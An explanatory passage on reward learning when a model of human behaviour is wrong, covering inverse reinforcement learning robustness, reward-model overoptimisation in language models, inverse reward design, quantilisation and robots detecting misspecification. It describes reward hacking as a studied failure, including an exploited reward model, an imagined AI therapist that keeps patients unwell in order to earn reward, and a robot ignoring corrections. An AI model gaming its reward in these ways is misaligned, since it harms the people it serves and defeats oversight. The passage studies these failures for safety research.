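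In two sets of experiments, small modelling errors produced small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally to the modelling error. These results were more encouraging than the formulas. The first set used three small grid worlds, where a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others undervalued delayed rewards. The system had to infer how much the goal was worth using a model that included neither bias. The second set used the video game Lunar Lander, where the system had to infer the position of a landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

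Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers built a series of behavioural models by mixing this human policy with a near-perfect one. As the human share rose, the estimate of the pad's position steadily improved, and the researchers found no sign of a small modelling error causing a terrible estimate.

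However, the experiments were fairly gentle tests. The system had only one number to infer each time, so it couldn't mistake an immediate drawback for a later benefit. The improved models in the human experiment also contained the right answer, mixed with something else, whereas a designer revising a model by hand could improve it on average and still leave it wrong in one important place. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk that covered this work, Dragan (2023) said that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". Hong and colleagues give a counterexample from a simple grid, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. This happens because going up can lead to something worth θ or to something worth 10 − θ.

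### Measuring an error by the rankings it changes

The Euclidean distance that Hong and colleagues use can be misleading. A reward function that gives aggressive treatment 2 and comfort care 0 is far from one that gives them 200 and 0, but both always lead to the same decisions. A reward function that gives them 0.01 and 0 is very close to one that gives them 0 and 0.01, but they rank the two options in opposite order.

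Skalse and Abate instead use a distance called STARC, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. The calculation first removes differences that don't affect the ranking. One of these is potential shaping, which moves reward earlier or later while compensating exactly for the discount rate. Another is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ only in these ways, the calculation picks the smallest and then divides it by its length, so that scale no longer matters. If s(R) is the result for a reward function R, then

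STARC distance between R₁ and R₂ = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. A reward function that gives all policies the same value is 0.5 away from every reward function that doesn't. The worst-case loss from optimising one reward function instead of the other, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, is guaranteed to be small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. Any other distance with this guarantee must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

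With this distance, Skalse and Abate define what it means for a behavioural model to tolerate an error. The system assumes the model f, but the person follows g. The model f is ε-robust to this error if every reward function that the system could infer lies within ε of the true one:

if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε

The definition also requires that f is accurate to within ε when it is correct, that f can explain any behaviour g produces, and that f and g differ.

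By this standard, a wrong Boltzmann temperature is harmless. In the patient's example, the assistant inferred a reward difference of 1.4 instead of 2. The Euclidean error is 0.6, but the STARC distance is zero because the treatments are still ranked correctly. In general, a wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward function by a positive constant. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using an earlier framework in which two reward functions either had the same ranking or didn't.

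The result assumes unlimited data. When data are scarce, a wrong temperature can make a system overconfident. If the patient's β is 0.5, three choices of aggressive treatment support odds of about 20 to 1 that they put length of life first, but the assistant, with β set to 1, calculates odds of 403 to 1. The result also assumes that a person has the same temperature in every situation, so it doesn't cover a patient who thinks hard about surgery and decides casually about everything else.

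Most other errors are more harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model cannot be robust to every kind of small error if it is continuous, meaning that small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann model is continuous. Under it, a patient who prefers aggressive treatment by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers comfort care by 0.01 chooses aggressive treatment 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking.

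One could object that such patients hardly care which treatment they get. STARC doesn't reflect this because it removes scale. Skalse and Abate agree that the example is not very worrying by itself, but they show that excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, since one can always add a large reward that doesn't affect the ranking. This answers the mathematical objection better than the practical one, because the enlarged reward function still describes someone who is nearly indifferent between the options.

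### A small mistake about the future

The result about discount rates is more troubling because it also applies to people with clear preferences. Suppose a drug gives the patient relief worth 17 this month and side effects worth −20 next month, while refusing it is worth 0. The patient acts as if next month's rewards count for 80% as much as this month's, so to them the drug is worth 17 − 0.8 × 20 = 1. With β = 1, they take it 73% of the time.

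The assistant assumes a discount rate of 0.9, so every reward function it can fit to the patient's behaviour makes the drug worth 1. But at that rate, the patient's real rewards make the drug worth 17 − 0.9 × 20 = −1. If 0.9 is the rate the patient would endorse on reflection, the assistant has the ranking backwards, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident in that ranking.

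A smaller error in the discount rate can do the same damage if the rewards are larger:

| Patient's discount rate | Relief now | Side effects later | Value the patient acts on | Value at a rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17 | −20 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.89 | 179 | −200 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.89 | 18.8 | −20 | 1 | 0.8 |

The example adapts one that Skalse and Abate use to explain the general mechanism. Adding γx to a reward now and subtracting x from the reward one step later changes nothing for someone with discount rate γ, because the two cancel. They don't cancel for someone with a different rate, and since x can be any size, the difference can outweigh everything else that person cares about. The theorem covers any behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including perfect choice and Boltzmann rationality. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, no such model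 is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an error of only 0.01 would be optimistic.

A wrong transition model causes the same failure. For example, someone who tries to move right on a slippery floor might be equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If each gives the opposite rewards for leftward moves, a person on the slippery floor would behave identically under either. On a dry floor, where people go exactly where they intend, the first reward function favours moving right and the second favours moving left. If a system is wrong about how slippery the person thinks the floor is, it can't tell which reward function to infer.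 The patient's false belief about pain relief is a mistake of this kind, since it concerns what comfort care leads to.

These pairs of reward functions also cause problems when the behavioural model is correct. A reward function is identifiable if behaviour determines it, and partially identifiable if behaviour only narrows the possibilities. Boltzmann choices narrow them to reward functions with the same ranking, which is enough if the system acts in the environment where it learned. Perfect choices reveal less, because someone who always takes the best option never shows how they rank the others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that neither kind of behaviour ensures a good result in an environment with a different transition model or discount rate. Even with a perfect model of people's behaviour, a system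 that learned from them on the slippery floor could send them the wrong way on the dry one.

### Why the two groups disagree

Hong and colleagues prove that a wrong discount rate does limited damage, while Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model of the usual kind can guarantee a small error. Both proofs can be correct because their assumptions differ.

One difference is that Hong and colleagues assume a maximum size for rewards. If every reward in the drug example must lie between -20 and 20, a discount error of 0.01 can't reverse the ranking, as the table's last row shows. But this limit prevents reversals only when a person's preferences are strong relative to it. If the patient valued the drug at 0.1 instead of 1, the same error could still reverse the ranking.

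Strong log-concavity is a much tighter restriction, because it rules out two different reward functions leading to identical choices. If two did, a reward function halfway between them would have to give every option a higher probability than they do, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that the best fit is not unique in most real cases, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. Log-concavity is demanding even apart from ambiguity, because as stated it applies to every situation and so fails if there is even one in which people would do the same thing whatever they valued. Hong and colleagues expect that a weaker assumption would be enough.

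The measured distortion also depends on the choice of distance. Euclidean distance counts a wrong temperature as an error and treats two barely different patients as nearly the same. STARC ignores the wrong temperature but treats the two patients as very different. STARC is the better guide to whether a system will make the right decision, but Euclidean distance gives less weight to wrong decisions that would do almost no harm.

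The two groups also seek different kinds of guarantee. Hong and colleagues limit the average error for one true reward function, across the datasets the person might produce. Skalse and Abate require accuracy for every reward function under consideration, so a single counterexample makes a model fail. Their 2024 article shows that the failures for discount rates and transition models are not rare, because every true reward function has an alternative that fits the same behaviour but ranks policies very differently in the changed setting. Knowing which values are common among people therefore doesn't help unless the system also limits which values it can infer.

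Such limits can work, but only if the true reward function also satisfies them. If rewards can depend only on the situation and the action, not on the outcome, the two reward functions for the slippery floor are ruled out. If only one event can carry a reward, potential shaping is ruled out too. But the drug has both a benefit and a later harm, so a system that allowed only one rewarded event could not represent both.

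Hong and colleagues' guarantee is therefore more relevant when a designer has good reason to believe that the reward function has a simple form with a few unknown numbers, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate's results are more relevant when the reward function could take almost any form, which is closer to the case of a system that tries to learn what a person values in general. Work from 2026 gives guarantees for narrower cases, such as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about people who are still learning what they like.

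### Choosing what to measure

Hong and colleagues' results give designers a reason to invest in better models of people. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound where its assumptions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, examining what it has learned, and combining it with other sources of evidence.

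The drug example shows why another source of evidence may be necessary. If a designer who was unsure of the patient's discount rate reran the assistant with several different rates, its advice would stay the same, because at each rate it would choose rewards that made the drug worth 1 and recommend it. Asking the patient to rate the relief and the side effects separately would be more useful. If the answers were 17 and −20 on the same scale, the assistant could calculate the drug's value at any rate. At 0.9 it would predict that the patient takes the drug only 27% of the time. The designer could compare this with the observed 73% and see that something in the model was wrong.

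## Acting while the value model may be wrong

Asking the patient separate questions about relief and side effects can expose a wrong discount rate, but the assistant often has to recommend something before anyone has checked. The harm from an error then depends on how the assistant uses its value model. The obvious method, searching for the plan with the highest score, tends to make errors larger.

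### Why searching harder enlarges errors

Suppose the assistant gives each possible treatment plan a score equal to the plan's true value plus a random error. The true values and the errors each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected error of a plan picked at random is zero. If the assistant scores ten plans and picks the highest, that plan's expected score is about 2.2, and half of that is error. With 1,000 plans, the expected score is about 4.6 and the expected error is 2.3. The top plan's expected error is above zero because a plan is more likely to score highest if its error is large and positive.

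*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula, in which the share of a high score that reflects true value is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Under these assumptions the patient still benefits from the wider search, because the expected true value of the chosen plan rises from 1.1 to 2.3, although the plan falls further short of its score. The wider search would lower the expected true value only if very large errors were more common than in a bell curve, or if raising the score damaged something else.

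### Values missing from the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine whose objective includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. The person always wants more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The machine can therefore raise its score by taking resources from the omitted attributes. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

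For example, suppose the patient has ten good hours a day to divide between treatment and family. The true value of a day is the natural logarithm of the treatment hours plus the natural logarithm of the family hours, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The assistant's score includes only the treatment term.

| Hours of treatment | Hours with family | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
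| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.3 |

The score is a good guide at first, because more treatment helps the patient until the hours are evenly split. The last step in the table raises the score by 0.01 but lowers the true value by 2.3.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad on balance. This is typical when each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, as it grows. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. The second condition would fail if visiting rules guaranteed the patient three hours a day with family. The worst the assistant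 could then do by adding treatment is to reach seven hours of it, where the true value is 3.0, still better than at the starting point.

The theorem holds for any algorithm the machine uses and any attributes the designer leaves out. In an example with a content recommender, the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value eventually fell below its starting level no matter which two of these the objective included. But the theorem describes optimisation that continues until the score can't go any higher, and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

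### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. The true reward followed a different curve for each:

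best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original, so it measures how far optimisation has changed the responses. The researchers fitted α and β to the results. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

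Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher peaks, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard in RLHF, had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the question with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and much smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest true reward. They also derived a ceiling on the gain:

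gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, using 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, raises the limit the data sets on the gain by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Judging by the formula, K should grow about as fast as log(pM). Optimising less than this leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and optimising more risks overoptimisation.

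The measured peaks closely fitted the predicted square root of a logarithm, even when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but returns diminish steeply on either curve. Both studies used a reward model in place of human judges, so neither tests what happens when the judges share a mistake, such as the patient's belief about comfort care.

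Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. The decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. Retraining a reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The underlying flaw can be ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained an apology.

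### Rewarding a step instead of the result

People often choose something for what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who dislikes the taste of vegetables but picks them over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that infers that she loves vegetables will cook more of them, but Alice would rather have a healthier ice cream.

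In reinforcement learning, the reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, while its value also includes the rewards that are likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues show that confusing the two can be disastrous. In their example, a machine starts in a state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a 1% chance of reaching an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can go on to a goal with a reward of 100, after which it returns to the start. A machine that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. By this measure, staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, while continuing to the goal earns an average of only 1.03. The machine therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any learned reward above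 0.99 for the intermediate state would have had the same effect.

This error can come from an ordinary misspecified behavioural model. If people compare single steps by their value but the system assumes they compare them by reward alone, with unlimited data it learns the value function and treats it as the reward function. The damage is severe when the system can rarely return to the goal but can easily stay at a step on the way to it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder towards a key and stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist a compulsion for one minute. Each success earns the therapist reward, which would end if the patient were cured and stopped coming.

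The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe a behavioural model that adds the expected future reward to each option, so a system can learn reward and value separately. This should help, but the three-state example tolerates only small errors, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that any system will separate the two perfectly.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

One way to limit the damage is to stop treating the objective as final. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function that a designer has written as evidence about what the designer wants. Their method takes three inputs: the written reward function, a model of the environment the designer had in mind, and a set of reward functions the designer might have meant. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in that environment:

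P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in the design environment)

The expected true reward is calculated for the behaviour that the written reward function would produce. This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to the choice of an objective. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward function.

In the main example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. When the robot later meets lava, it would go through it if it took the reward function literally. Under inverse reward design, the robot can infer that Alice's function gives no evidence about lava, because the environment she designed it for had none, and any penalty or bonus for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Its posterior over the reward for lava therefore stays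 wide.

Planning for the average reward function would ignore this uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added risk-averse planning, which avoids routes that score badly under some plausible reward functions. In simulated worlds where lava covered 5% of the ground, robots that planned this way entered it much less often than robots that followed the written function. The method worked even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The robots did worse when they had to rely on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

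The method makes a robot avoid a pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava, because both are unfamiliar. An experimental drug that might change the patient's personality would be similarly unfamiliar to the care-planning assistant, so risk-averse planning would rule it out even for a patient who would gladly take it.

### Choosing for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues implemented risk-averse planning as a worst-case choice. The system samples plausible reward functions from its posterior, scores each plan by its lowest reward under any of them, and picks the plan with the highest score.

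The rule's choice can depend on where each reward function sets its zero, which is arbitrary. Suppose the operation is worth 12 and comfort care 6 if the patient puts length of life first, and they are worth 1 and 2 if the patient puts comfort first. The worst cases are 1 for the operation and 2 for comfort care, so the rule picks comfort care. Adding 10 to both comfort-first rewards doesn't change what a comfort-first patient prefers, but the worst cases become 11 for the operation and 6 for comfort care, so the rule now picks the operation.

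The solution is to measure every plan against a reference, such as staying put. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) includes this among the standard ways to compute a cautious policy. The choice of reference affects which plans the rule rejects. If the reference is comfort care, a plan must be at least as good as comfort care under every hypothesis, so the rule rejects the operation, which is 6 better under one hypothesis but 1 worse under the other. In their tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when the reference was typical behaviour in the design environment, probably because the test worlds were similar to that environment.

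Worst-case choice also ignores how likely each hypothesis is. After three choices of aggressive treatment, the assistant gives "comfort first" a probability of 0.25%, but that hypothesis can still rule out the operation. If the designer excludes hypotheses below 1%, it no longer can. The patient's treatment then depends on the cut-off, and the method includes no rule for setting it.

### Optimising less

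Another approach is to limit the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for this. It considers a fixed objective, chosen in advance by the designer, that scores only outcomes. Its theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the person's values the objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. The minimum is inversely proportional to the chance that an agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. If that chance is at most one in a million, the theorem multiplies the information needed by a million, because the objective has to cover so many alternatives. An agent that acts at random is safe under the same conditions because it isn't competent enough to do great harm.

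Marklund and colleagues also prove that even when an objective contains very little information, optimising it to some limited extent can do better than acting with no information. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or group of similar outcomes, does not help predict the value of another. Human values are probably more regular than this, so a safe objective may need less information than the theorem implies.

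*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines quantilisation, a rule for limited optimisation. The inputs are a score, a fraction q and a base distribution, which is a source of options that people trust. The system ranks the options by score and draws one at random from the top q of the distribution.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 plans that doctors wrote for similar patients, and q is 10%. The assistant picks one of the 100 highest-scoring plans at random. If the top plan ranks there because of an error and would be a disaster, an assistant that quantilises will choose it 1% of the time, while one that maximises the score will always choose it. More generally, quantilising can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Limits on KL divergence in RLHF serve a similar purpose by keeping the language model close to its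 starting point.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it, but also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If the doctors rarely asked patients what they thought comfort care involved, most of the 1,000 plans could contain the same mistake. Small risks also add up. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is 63%. Raising q reduces the risk but brings the assistant closer to copying an ordinary plan. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold as given and leaves open how a system could adjust it on its own.

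### Penalising side effects

If the harm comes from attributes that the objective omits, the designer can try to stop the machine from affecting them. One method is a side-effect penalty, which needs a measure of how much each plan changes the world compared with some baseline. The machine subtracts a multiple of that change from each plan's score and picks the plan with the highest remaining score.

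Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse an ideal version in which the machine keeps every omitted attribute constant. Suppose the patient starts with one hour of treatment, six hours with family and three free hours. The assistant can raise treatment to four hours and must then stop. The true value rises from 1.8 to 3.2, and every gain in the score is a real gain for the patient.

Designers usually omit attributes because they didn't think of them or couldn't measure them, so they can't tell the machine to hold them constant. Researchers have instead tried to penalise changes to the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to measure how far the world differs from what it would have been without the machine, but they expect that making this robust will remain difficult. Curing a patient would be a large change by such a measure, while letting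 the disease run its course would count as no side effect.

### Asking before acting

The methods above work around the system's doubt, whereas a question can remove it. Van Roy points out that the story of King Midas could have ended well if the genie had asked whether "everything" included food. The difficulty is knowing when a question is worth its cost. A system should ask when

expected loss from acting now − expected loss after hearing the answer > cost of asking

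Suppose the operation would lose the patient 100 units of value if they put comfort first. Asking them takes time and effort worth 1 unit, and we assume for now that their answer removes all doubt. After seeing three choices of aggressive treatment, the assistant assigns a 0.25% probability to the patient putting comfort first. Its expected loss from acting without asking is 0.25% × 100, or 0.25 units. This is less than the 1 unit lost by asking, so it books the operation.

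This calculation assumes that the behavioural model is right. Suppose the designer instead allows a 5% chance, even after those three choices, that the model is uninformative about this patient. In that case both hypotheses are still equally likely, and the expected loss is

(0.95 × 0.25% × 100) + (0.05 × 50% × 100) = 0.24 + 2.5 ≈ 2.7

The assistant should now ask. The chance that the model is uninformative accounts for 2.5 of the expected loss, more than nine-tenths of the total, and asking becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 1.5%. Observing more choices of aggressive treatment would reduce the other 0.24 but not the 2.5, unless those choices were also evidence that the model is sound.

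A question is less useful when the answer is unreliable. Suppose the answer is right only 90% of the time, and wrongly withholding the operation also carries a loss of 100. If the patient answers "comfort", the probability of "comfort first" rises from 2.7% to only 20%. The assistant would book the operation anyway, so asking would not help. But if postponing the operation for a patient who puts length of life first carries a loss of only 5, a 20% chance is enough reason to wait. The question then reduces the expected loss from 2.7 to about 0.8, which is enough to justify asking it. Questions are therefore most useful when one of the possible mistakes is much easier to undo than the other.

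The wording of the assistant's question also matters. If a patient is mistaken about comfort care and the assistant asks which treatment they want, their answer will just repeat the mistake. The assistant should instead ask what they expect each treatment to involve.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way to choose questions for robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The method starts with an estimate of which features the person demonstrated well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no weight. The robot then shows the person two movements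 at a time and asks which they prefer, choosing each pair so that the answer should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

In simulation, this recovered the true preferences an average of 13.0% better than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the revised starting estimate and the explanations both improved what the robot learned, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. However, some participants disliked focusing on one feature when they wanted to balance several. The method also depends on the initial diagnosis, because the robot discards good information if it wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected.

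Merker and colleagues choose the question with the highest information gain, which isn't always the one that matters most to the decision. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the patient prefers morning appointments. Asking about this would provide one bit of information, while asking about length of life and comfort, where the assistant has 2.7% doubt, would provide only about 0.18 bits. The assistant would therefore ask about appointments, even though the other question could prevent an expected loss of 2.7.

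### What caution can't cover

These methods protect only against errors that the system can represent in some way. Inverse reward design and worst-case choice need a hypothesis close to the truth, quantilisation needs a base distribution free of the same error, and a side-effect penalty needs a measure that registers the harm. The 5% in the act-or-ask calculation is more general because it allows for the behavioural model being uninformative for any reason, but it doesn't cover a systematically misleading model. The hospital can't work out the right figure from the patient's choices, but it could estimate it by interviewing a sample of patients and counting how often the assistant had misread them. Detectors that look for signs of a failing reward model may catch other errors, and an off switch may also help if the system has reason to leave it under people's control.

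Too much caution is also harmful. If the assistant's 0.25% doubt were accurate, asking in 1,000 such cases would lose 1,000 units, while acting without asking would lose 250 on average. Delay can do far more harm than asking. If the disease is spreading quickly and waiting for an answer would harm the patient by 5 units, the assistant should act even when the expected loss from acting is 2.7.

The losses in these calculations are estimates of what the patient values, so a wrong value model can also make the assistant misjudge when to be careful. If the assistant put the loss from an unwanted operation at 30 instead of 100, its expected loss would be 0.8 and it would book the operation without asking. A hospital can guard against this by requiring the assistant to ask before any irreversible procedure that can safely wait, whatever the result of the calculation.

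## Noticing the error from people's reactions

Making the assistant ask before an irreversible procedure limits the damage from a mistake in its value model but doesn't correct the mistake. People's reactions may reveal it, such as when they make choices the model assigned a low probability, push a robot's arm aside, give orders that seem to make no sense, or complain. Ordinary Bayesian updating is not enough for a system to detect the mistake from these reactions.

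### Why the posterior raises no alarm

A posterior always divides 100% of the probability among the hypotheses a system already has. A person's choice changes that division only through the ratios between the hypotheses' likelihoods, so a choice that was very unlikely under every hypothesis can have the same effect as one that was likely under all of them. The calculation compares the hypotheses with each other but doesn't test whether any of them fits the person's choices well.

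Suppose a model of a fair coin allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. The two hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds on 80% by four and each tail divides them by four, so 55 heads in 100 tosses, an unremarkable result, puts the odds on 80% at about a million to one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a similar case where a Bayesian becomes strongly convinced that one of two equally bad hypotheses is better.

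*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the least wrong hypothesis, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, adds that the posterior's measure of uncertainty is then unreliable. A common adjustment, raising each likelihood to a power below one, would make the assistant less overconfident but leave it with the same two hypotheses.

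Statisticians check a model's fit as a separate step. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends simulating new data from the fitted model and seeing whether the real data look similar. This can show that a model is wrong even when nobody has a better one.

The patient who wants to live until a daughter's wedding, and wants only comfort after it, might choose aggressive treatment ten times before the wedding and comfort care ten times after. The assistant's posterior would then be back at even odds, where it started. But under either hypothesis, the patient should pick their preferred option about 88% of the time. The chance of an even split over 20 choices would then be about 3 in 100,000, so seeing one is strong evidence that neither hypothesis is right.

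### Situational confidence

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a test of fit into the inference itself. Modellers usually choose a fixed value for β, the Boltzmann formula's measure of reliability. Bobu and colleagues instead had a robot infer β together with θ, the reward weights:

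P(θ, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

The robot calculates this for every combination of θ and β on a grid. If some θ explains the behaviour well, the robot assigns it a high β, because a high β concentrates probability on what the person did. If no θ explains the behaviour, a low β fits better, because it treats the person as acting almost at random. Bobu and colleagues call this estimate of β the robot's situational confidence. The robot flags a possible error when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ.

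Because the formula can't separate the length of θ from β, Bobu and colleagues fixed that length at one. What counts as a low β still varies by task, so they suggest using simulated examples to set the threshold.

The care-planning assistant could use the same method. If it starts with equal probabilities for β = 0 and β = 1, the ten choices of each treatment raise the probability of β = 0 to 99.98% under both hypotheses. The posterior over the patient's values is still even, but the assistant now has evidence that its model is inadequate.

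Depending on the setting, the system can then stop and ask the person what they meant, or it can learn less from the input by lowering β. At β = 0, every reward function makes the behaviour equally likely, so the system's estimate of the person's values does not change. At slightly higher values of β, the estimate changes a little.

Bobu and colleagues suggest a third option for a robot that receives occasional corrections, which is to ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on with the task. This protects the value model, but it could be dangerous if the person was trying to prevent something the robot doesn't know about. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), Zurek, Bobu and colleagues instead had their robot stop assisting and give the user back control when none of the goals it knew could explain the user's input. This is the better default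 for an assistant that could book an operation.

### Tests with demonstrations and corrections

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf to a table. The robot's model included only the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop.

| What people tried to do | In the robot's model? | What the robot inferred |
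|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the robot's hand away from their body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
| Keep the cup away from their body while in a different position | No | From some demonstrations, that they wanted to avoid the laptop, with high confidence |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

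The first two results are what the method should produce. In the third case, some routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the wrong hypothesis, that people were avoiding the laptop, explained them well. Other people took a short route around their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in every explanation of those routes. When it combined all 12 demonstrations, it still favoured the laptop explanation, but with less confidence than when people really were avoiding the laptop.

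More varied data helped there because some routes separated the two explanations. The patient who wrongly believes that comfort care rules out pain relief is a harder case, because the mistake affects every choice between the two treatments in the same way. After ten choices of aggressive treatment, an assistant that infers β would put 99.3% probability on β = 1. Its situational confidence would be high even though it had inferred the opposite of the patient's values.

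The table task led to the opposite mistake. The robot's formula favoured lowering the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations looked like poor attempts at a goal the robot already represented. Low situational confidence can therefore mean that the robot doesn't represent something people care about, or only that its behavioural model is wrong about how people pursue a goal it does represent. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between the two.

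A second experiment used corrections, for which the full calculation would be too slow. The robot instead compares the person's push, u, with the smallest push that would have changed the features in its model by the same amounts, u*:

estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

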